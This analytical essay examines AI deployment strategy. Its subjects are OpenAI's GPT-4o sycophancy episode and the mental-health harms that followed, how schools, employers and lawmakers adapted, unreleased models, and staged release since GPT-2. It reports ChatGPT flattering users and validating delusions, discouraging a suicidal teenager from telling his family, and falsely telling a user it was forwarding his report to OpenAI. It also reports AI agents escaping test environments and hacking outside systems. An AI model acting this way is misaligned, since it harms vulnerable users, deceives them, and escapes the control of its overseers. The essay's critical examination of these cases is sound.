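In 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, an interface on which other companies can build products. It worried mostly about influence operations, in which propagandists would use the model to write disinformation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had foreseen some of this misuse, but not how common it would be.

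OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers as a safeguard, because human propagandists had often written long articles. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. OpenAI applied some lessons to later models. For example, it built classifiers that detect hate speech and other unwanted content, and used them to filter training data.

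This is reasonable evidence that developers discover unexpected misuse once people use a model, although it comes from OpenAI alone. The pilot study needed only a few customers. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to act on misuse it had no clear policy for.

Another early warning had less effect. Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the internal debate that followed. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult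 content. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She also co-wrote the 2022 account, which mentions self-harm only as a type of content to detect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user, by flattery but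 also by validating doubts, fuelling anger or encouraging impulsive actions.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automated tests looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The main warning came from staff who tested the model by talking to it and thought it felt off. Some of them created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because trial users had liked it, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

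The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Wide release therefore exposed the problem within two days, but some of the testing had already caught it. The people who tested the model by hand had noticed it, and the company gave more weight to its metrics. Sycophancy was also a known kind of failure. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had published guidelines instructing its models to avoid it. Testing for sycophancy before launch would probably have caught the problem without exposing hundreds of millions of people to it.

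The A/B test also complicates the claim that use reveals failures, because real users tried the update and the results favored it even though it was sycophantic. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A larger trial with the same measurements would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked the update.

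OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It also said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It is doubtful that staff warnings in general now count for more, because executives later ignored two employees who raised security concerns months before the agent incidents of 2026, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

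### Harms that took longer to notice

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, but OpenAI wanted to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. In March he had received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. But as with GPT-3, OpenAI mainly looked for the harms it expected. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

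Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that their newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his life in April. The chatbot had repeatedly suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August. OpenAI has responded that their complaint quoted his chats selectively. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

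Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common such conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A third group, which overlaps with the first two, was the 0.15% who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

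These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of them would have been unwell anyway. They are also sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds 4 of them but wrongly flags 3 of the other 9,995. It would arrive at the same 0.07%, although almost half of the people it flagged would be false alarms. (These detection rates are invented.)

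OpenAI improved its models. On its new automated test of difficult mental health conversations, an October update of GPT-5 gave compliant responses 92% of the time, up from 27% for the August version. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases in which its existing models fell short, so the older version was almost certain to score badly. Ratings by clinicians are probably more informative. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though two clinicians agreed on a response only 71% to 77% of the time. The child-safety group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford also judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but found that it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

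### How long the corrections took

The table starts each clock at the earliest sign in the published record. OpenAI may have known about some of the problems sooner.

| Problem | Early sign | Main correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in the April update | Complaints at launch, 25 April 2025 | Return to the March version, 28–29 April | 4 days |
| Flattery in the March version | Emails to Altman, March 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default, August 2025 | About 5 months |
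| Validation of delusions | Emails to Altman, March 2025 | GPT-5 update, October 2025 | About 7 months |
| No alerts to parents of teenagers at risk | Raine's death, April 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | About 5 months |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | OpenAI's admission, August 2025 | Some gains in October 2025, further training in May 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| No way to alert a trusted person for adults | OpenAI considers the idea, August 2025 | Trusted contact feature, 2026 | At least 6 months |

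OpenAI took days to fix the public failure that embarrassed it, but months to address the harms that happened in private conversations. The people harmed had not agreed to take part in a trial, and some were in no state to judge how the chatbot was affecting them. Later users got most of the benefit. When OpenAI argues that it is better to make mistakes while the stakes are low, it means low for society as a whole, not necessarily for each user.

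Learning is also hard to separate from legal pressure. GPT-5 was already out when the Raine family sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain that improvement. But OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published only a week after the company's August admission, promised parental controls within a month and said the wider work was already under way. Both explanations could be true, and the lawsuit may mainly have affected the timing.

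Commercial pressure worked against the corrections. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Withdrawing a model also becomes harder once people depend on it, and some users had grown attached to GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in February 2026 they were building their own versions of the model because they were about to lose it.

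Some of the later protections have worked poorly. The trusted contact feature is hard to find (Chatterjee, 2026, *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*). Common Sense Media, which had praised GPT-5 a year earlier, found in 2026 tests that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The parental alerts have also failed (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

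### Whether the public has to be involved

The lessons that OpenAI credited to iterative deployment in July 2026 all came from use inside the company. Developers can therefore sometimes learn from use without releasing a model to the public, though different groups of users can reveal different things.

**Internal use** shows how a model behaves on long, real tasks that are hard to reproduce in tests. The developer can watch closely and stop the model quickly. But employees of an AI company are a small and unusual group, so they can learn a lot about a model's tendency to ignore instructions but rather little about how a lonely teenager or a professional fraudster will use it.

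**Trusted testers** bring skills and habits that employees lack. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's new voice mode thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. These hints of emotional attachment came a year before the sycophantic updates and helped prompt OpenAI's first study of users' emotional well-being. However, a small group of testers cannot show how common such attachment is, and testers know that they are testing a product.

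Public release is best at showing how common a problem is and at exposing misuse by people whom no developer would invite to a trial. It also reveals rare harms, but a much smaller trial can reveal some of them too. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations in a given week, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users has about an even chance of including none of them. With 4,300 users, the chance of including at least one is about 95%. A trial of a few thousand people could therefore have shown that such conversations happen, long before hundreds of millions had access. Deaths are so much rarer that no trial of this size could be expected to reveal the risk directly.

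Somebody also has to examine the conversations. In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks in a delusion, lasting nearly a month, that the fate of the world was in his hands. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of the episode and finds that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages. Brooks tried to report the episode through ChatGPT itself, which falsely told him it was sending the conversation to OpenAI for review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that searches through millions of messages and cannot keep up. More users produce more evidence, but past a certain point a developer learns little from the additional evidence unless it also hires more people or builds better tools to examine the conversations.

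Developers learn things from public release that they cannot learn from the narrower stages, especially about misuse and about harms that are rare or slow. The case for public release is strongest once a developer has acted on what its staff, testers and volunteers can tell it, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-4o.

### When lessons do not carry over

Changes to a model can make a lesson outdated. Many safeguards for AI assistants check one action at a time. OpenAI found that these checks were no longer enough for models that work for hours or days, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its new monitoring system therefore checks the whole sequence of actions.

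Test results can also make a problem look solved when it isn't. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that new training had improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. A score can rise by 50% only if it starts at two thirds or lower, so either the new tests were much harder or the models had become less reliable. Either way, the 95% figure was a poor guide to how the models would do on the next set of conversations.

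People also change how they use a model. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it was seeing much more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. A model can become riskier as its users come to trust it more, even if the developer doesn't change it.

Sometimes what a developer has learned does not reach the people who decide on a launch. OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance before the April update, but their work was not part of the launch process. Since October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models have included emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

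OpenAI generally responds to such failures by saying that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should combine testing with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or withdraw a model. This is correct, but it does not excuse a missing test for a failure that the developer already knows about. OpenAI also limits the argument for iterative deployment, saying that it relies on real-world use to spot subtle or emerging problems, such as changes in tone, and tests extensively for known catastrophic risks before launch. Changes in tone turned out to be more dangerous than this division suggests. For a risk such as help with biological weapons, an attack might be the first clear evidence of the problem from public use.

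## How society has adapted to released models

Schools, employers and lawmakers have responded to released models since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. But much of that response is people using AI, and some of the rest is researchers measuring its effects. Changes that required an institution to act usually took years, while in 2026 some AI capabilities went from almost absent to very strong within months.

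### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, the 2024 paper by Jamie Bernardi and four colleagues, gives a useful way to tell adaptation from mere use. It describes the path to harm in five steps. Somebody develops a capability, the capability becomes available, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Developers and regulators can intervene in the first two steps by changing the technology or restricting who gets it. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and intervenes later:

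- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or more costly.
- **Defence** makes it less likely that harmful use succeeds.
- **Remedy** limits the damage once it has succeeded.

The paper's running example is spear phishing, in which criminals send emails tailored to a particular employee to get into a company's systems. The company can avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find, and it can defend itself by training staff and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by planting misleading documents among the real ones, so that buyers of the stolen files cannot rely on them.

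By this definition, OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT are not adaptation, because they change the model. Using AI is not adaptation either, and it can make more adaptation necessary. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it.

Bernardi and his colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, work out possible responses, carry them out, and measure whether they work. Releasing a model mostly helps with the first step, because it shows how people use the system and what goes wrong. A society can recognize a risk and still be slow to act, as it was with smoking, where it took decades to introduce measures after people widely understood the danger. The researchers think adapting to AI is harder because AI changes faster and often causes harm less directly.

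### Schools and universities

ChatGPT could write a passable school essay on the day it came out. New York City's public schools blocked it in January 2023, about five weeks later, and lifted the ban in May. The ban was a form of avoidance, but not a very effective one, since students could still use ChatGPT at home.

Schools and universities took longer to adopt formal rules. When UNESCO surveyed more than 450 of them in 2023, fewer than 10% had formal guidance on generative AI. By 2025, roughly half of American students and teachers were using AI for school, but only 45% of principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on it, according to *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), by the research organization RAND.

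British universities were quicker to write rules on generative AI than to teach students to use it. The Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* found that 80% of undergraduates considered their university's AI policy clear, but only 36% had received help from their university in developing AI skills. The share who used generative AI for assessed work had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. A clear policy is a response to ChatGPT, but it doesn't ensure that a degree still measures what a student can do. Universities would have adapted in the stronger sense if they had changed their assessments and checked that the new ones worked.

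Students have also changed what they study. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges in autumn 2026, by 12.3% at two-year colleges and by 10.4% at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and enrolment in health programmes at four-year colleges rose by 6.2%. Undergraduates are therefore mostly choosing other subjects rather than forgoing college.

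This could be a real case of avoidance, by individuals rather than institutions. A student who expects AI to take over entry-level programming can study nursing instead. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists AI-driven uncertainty in technology as one cause of this autumn's enrolment trends, alongside affordability and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. The loan limits can't easily explain why computing enrolment fell just as sharply among undergraduates, but a weak job market for programmers could, whether or not AI weakened it.

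Colleges reacted later than their students. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a long expansion that ended abruptly. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose every year from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, about two years after ChatGPT appeared, and then fell to 555 in 2025. MarketWatch reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors majoring in computer science but only 34 juniors.

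This kind of adaptation is slow even when students react at once, because a degree takes years. Most people who completed a four-year degree in spring 2026 had started before ChatGPT was released, and most who started this autumn will graduate in 2030. The new students have to guess which skills will be valuable several generations of models from now. If demand for programmers recovers, many of those who avoided computing in 2026 will have guessed wrong.

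### Work

AI quickly became useful for programming. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that the best systems solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering problems, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. By mid-2025, 46% of American adults in one survey were using language models at work.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a paper by three economists, uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. In its August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. On the same measure, the gap was about 15% in July 2025, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网.

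The 19% figure is the gap in employment of young people between exposed and less exposed occupations, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. If their employment in less exposed occupations had grown by a hypothetical 5%, a 19% gap would mean that it had fallen by about 15% in the exposed ones. Employers mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The declines occurred mainly where AI does a worker's tasks instead of helping with them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the economists found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

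They call their results descriptive, not causal, and give reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for rising interest rates, two popular rival explanations.

Statistics Canada's findings are less alarming. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. They could not tell whether the more recent trends came from AI, post-pandemic adjustment, rapid demographic change or trade tensions with the United States. Canadian businesses have also been hiring less whatever their exposure to AI, according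 to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*, and almost 90% of firms that adopted AI told Statistics Canada that their headcount had not changed. MoneySense reported on a newer study by the agency under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

If hiring falls equally for workers more and less exposed to AI, AI is probably not the main cause. But The Logic reports that Bank of Canada researchers found a widening gap in how readily the most and least exposed workers found jobs, from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025, with almost no difference in how often they lost or left jobs. Banque de France's *Generative AI* describes a similar pattern. Permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, while firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as one would otherwise expect.

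*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no rise in American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Hiring could still have fallen in occupations exposed to AI, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but how much of the decline it explains remains very uncertain.

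Even if AI explains the whole decline in jobs for beginners, the framework of Bernardi and his colleagues would treat that decline as a harm to which others must adapt, not as an adaptation. Employers have adjusted to AI in a way that may benefit them but harms young workers. A remedy could be financial compensation, and a defence could be a new way of training people whose first tasks AI has taken over. Such training matters, the commentary on 虎嗅网 explains, because beginners used to develop judgement through low-risk work such as searches, first drafts and spreadsheets. A firm that gives all of this work to AI saves money now but may later lack experienced staff.

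So far, the response to this risk has mostly been to measure it. The Stanford economists now publish indicators that let others follow the changes, which is valuable but belongs to the first part of the cycle. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* warns that delay could be harmful here, because labour market disruption is harder to deal with once it has led to mass dissatisfaction and instability than in the early stages of automation. Meanwhile, AI use keeps spreading. In Canada, 29% of workers say they regularly use AI at work, and mentions of AI in job postings nearly doubled in 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

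### Law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, ten months after OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to developers. The proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and contained no rules for general-purpose models. Member states began adding such rules before ChatGPT came out, and six days after its launch they agreed on a text that covered general-purpose systems. The European Parliament went considerably further in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final rules that December.

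The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with a Code of Practice to help them comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

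Most of these rules change how developers build and release models, so they fall outside the strict definition of adaptation but within the broader one, which includes anything governments do to reduce the harm from a given capability. The Act also helps others adapt. It requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and schools, firms and security teams can learn from such reports what to prepare for.

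The United States had no federal law on frontier AI in December 2026, though some states had acted, including California with SB 53. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on the training of very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Members of Congress have since made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) notes that most measures in one of these, the SAFE AI Act, would start 18 months after it becomes law. Even if Congress passed it immediately, they would not start until mid-2028.

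Europeans and Americans got access to most of the same models at around the same time, but only the EU passed a binding law on them, largely because it already had a bill that legislators could amend. This shows that exposure to a model is not enough to produce such a response, though it may be necessary.

### Institutional speed and capability speed

| Area | Capability | First response | Late 2026 |
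|---|---|---|---|
| Schools and universities | Passable essays, November 2022 | Bans in some schools, January 2023 | Students use AI widely and avoid computing degrees; teaching lags behind |
| Work | SWE-bench scores rise from 4.4% to 71.7%, 2023–2024 | Economists document weak employment of young workers, August 2025 | The gap has reached 19%; the response consists mostly of measurement |
| EU law | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Member states' text, December 2022 | The Commission has had enforcement powers for four months |
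| US federal law | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Executive order, October 2023 | The order is gone; three major bills are pending |

Capabilities advanced much faster in 2026. The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI system to work out how to act in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the best models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

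That took eight months. The EU took more than five times as long to get from ChatGPT's release to enforceable rules, and a four-year degree takes six times as long. The comparison is crude, because a higher score on a reasoning test does not by itself require a school or a court to change anything. They are affected by how people use the model, which depends on prices, habits and rules as well as capability.

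Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but their central argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* is that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on capability. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless somebody finds a way to make them faster. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

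If they are right, society has more time than the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. Workplace evidence partly supports them. Nearly half of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025, and a year later economists still found no displacement of workers across the economy.

However, the bottleneck slows only the effects that have to pass through an organization. British students didn't wait for their universities before using AI in their assessed work. A fraudster doesn't need to reform an institution either, but a bank may have to in order to protect its customers from fraud. Slow institutions can therefore delay the benefits and the defences while doing little to delay misuse. This is probably the most important limit on how reassuring their argument is.

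Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can give people time to shape AI's effects, but they don't treat slow change as a solution, and they criticize people who want to preserve existing institutions for their own sake. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They have an interest in calling it neglected, since they were announcing a new research organization that will work on resilience. But the record in education and work also suggests that it is neglected. There has been plenty of use and a fair amount of measurement, but few responses have been shown to work.

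This leaves part of OpenAI's argument intact, since slow institutions need an early start. It also suggests that even very gradual releases could lead to little adaptation unless someone funds and organizes it. Altman seems to accept this, since he promised in April 2026 that OpenAI would make significant use of its foundation's resources to support work on resilience.

### When the strongest models stay unreleased

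OpenAI argues for release on the grounds that people learn about a technology by using it. Altman wrote that working out how to live with each level of capability "cannot be done in a vacuum". The response of schools gives this some support. Many teachers had surely read that language models could write essays, but schools changed their rules only when their own students began handing such essays in.

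But the public has not had access to every new level of capability as it appeared. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians could read the manuscripts but could not test the model themselves to learn how it behaved or where it failed.

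A delay between building a model and releasing it would matter less if it were constant than if it varied. If a developer reaches a new level of capability every eight months and releases each one four months later, the public still has eight months between levels. If the developer withholds one level and then releases the next, people face two levels at once, which is the kind of jump that iterative deployment is meant to prevent.

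Unreleased models can also harm people who never had a chance to adapt to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Act, which is the EU's main response to powerful models, does not fully cover the period before release.

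However, people can sometimes adapt without using a model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* lists sources of information available before release, including tests for dangerous capabilities and reports on the computing power developers use. It also gives the example of two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software vulnerabilities.

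A more dramatic example came on 5 December 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, withheld the methods and brought forward their own switch to newer standards. Others could begin responding without using the models.

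Cryptography is an unusually favourable case, though, because experts already had replacement standards and a short warning was enough to tell organizations what to do. A headteacher who learns that an unreleased model is much better at tutoring has no equivalent standard to adopt, and would have to find out how particular pupils use the model, which skills they stop practising and which kinds of homework still make sense. Disclosure can replace release when the problem is technical and the fix exists, but it is a poor substitute when the response depends on how people behave.

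### Whether gradual release made the difference

The release of models was at least part of the reason schools and lawmakers adapted, but an abrupt release would have prompted some of the same changes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* still recommends staged release to give society more time to adapt.

The history of ChatGPT fits poorly with the claim that gradual release helps society adapt. Developers had been able to build on GPT-3 since 2020, and by 2022 OpenAI was offering them models similar to the one behind ChatGPT. Schools hardly reacted during those two and a half years, and the European Commission's original draft of the AI Act didn't mention general-purpose models. The reaction came when OpenAI released a free chatbot to the public. This supports Altman's view that very wide access matters, but the earlier years of limited access seem to have done little to prepare schools.

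A defender of gradual release could answer that the relevant steps came later. People got used to ChatGPT in 2022, then to more capable chatbots, and then to agents that work on their own. Without the earlier models, the agents of 2026 would have met teachers and regulators with no experience of AI at all. This is plausible, and several observations could test it:

- **Earlier and later exposure:** Some school districts blocked ChatGPT in 2023, while similar ones allowed it. If experience with weaker models helps, the districts that allowed it should have had workable assessments sooner when stronger models arrived. If both groups changed at the same time, the stronger models were probably enough.
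- **The origin of the response:** An employer who redesigned training for beginners after problems with a 2024 model, and had the new programme running before agents arrived, would be good evidence for gradual release. An employer who began only when agents could do most of a beginner's work would have responded to an abrupt release in the same way.
- **Sudden capabilities:** Some abilities reach the public without a noticeably weaker version first. If people adapt to these just as quickly and as well, gradual release deserves little credit for the adaptation that follows it.
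- **Whether old measures fit new models:** Rules or defences that people designed for one generation should still work, perhaps with small changes, on the next. If institutions have to start again each time, the intermediate releases gave them little useful preparation.

The enrolment figures and hiring studies cannot be used to draw these distinctions, because they compare subjects or occupations rather than institutions with different histories of access to AI. A fall in computing enrolment would look much the same whether AI had become good at programming over several small public releases or in a single one.

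The AI Act may soon provide a better test. Legislators settled its rules for general-purpose models in 2023, when they were familiar with chatbots but had little experience with agents. If the Commission can use those rules to investigate agents that broke out of their test environments, Europe's early experience with weaker models will have helped it deal with much stronger ones. If the Act's research exemption prevents this, legislators will have to amend the Act while the agents keep improving.

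## Releasing to a few first, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

Before ChatGPT, the people who built on OpenAI's language models were mostly software developers, who had no particular reason to warn schools. A company can choose its first users more deliberately. In a staged release, it starts with a few users or weaker versions of a model and widens access over time. This can give the people best placed to prevent harm a head start over those who want to cause it.

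### How a staged release works

A staged release normally has three steps:

1. **Limited access:** The developer gives the model to people it has chosen, such as security researchers or companies whose software runs on millions of computers.
2. **Preparation:** These people look for ways the model could cause harm and repair what they can, while the developer improves its own safeguards.
3. **Wider access:** The developer lets more people use the model once it thinks the preparation is sufficient, or that waiting longer would achieve little.

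*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between release stages as a chance to watch for malicious users and study potential harms. It notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

The developer controls these steps only for its own model. Toner's adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare, ends if somebody else builds an equivalent model or leaks the original. Preparation succeeds only if defenders have finished by then.

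No developer can indefinitely delay wide access to a given level of ability, because matching that level soon becomes much cheaper. Toner argues that governments can keep track of the few companies able to train the best models, but that this does little to stop someone else from reaching a level those companies passed two years ago. She compares the problem to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. She would rather use the time before an ability spreads to teach operators of critical infrastructure what attacks to expect, build the newest models' abilities into common security software, and plan the recovery from a major attack.

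Toner herself worries that the buffer may be too short, and it has been shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out simulated cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, similarly found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was roughly as good at hacking as a Claude model from February.

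Another objection is that attackers may not need the best models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models. He says criminals can use open-weight models, for example, to run long scams on many victims in convincing language. If he is right, a buffer for the strongest model protects people only from attacks that require that model.

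Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nolan that gradual release can also expose the public to a danger before anyone has dealt with it. This is a stronger objection to releasing weaker versions to everyone than to giving a few trusted defenders access to a strong model.

### GPT-2: a buffer with few attackers

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. The company had built four versions with different numbers of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and it published them from smallest to largest over nine months.

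| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program that detects GPT-2's texts |

Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the model as OpenAI's partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what the partners and OpenAI learned about misuse, credibility and detection.

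OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, probably because of the press coverage, but little sign that they had the skills or plans to do it. By mid-May they were discussing it less. OpenAI was much less able to monitor well-funded groups, but it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

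Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. They picked the most readable stories from each version. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, similar to the rate for real New York Times articles. In a follow-up study without hand-picked stories, the last increase in size made less difference to credibility than the one before. The version OpenAI released in August therefore already had most of the largest version's ability to write believable news, and withholding the largest version for another three months probably prevented little.

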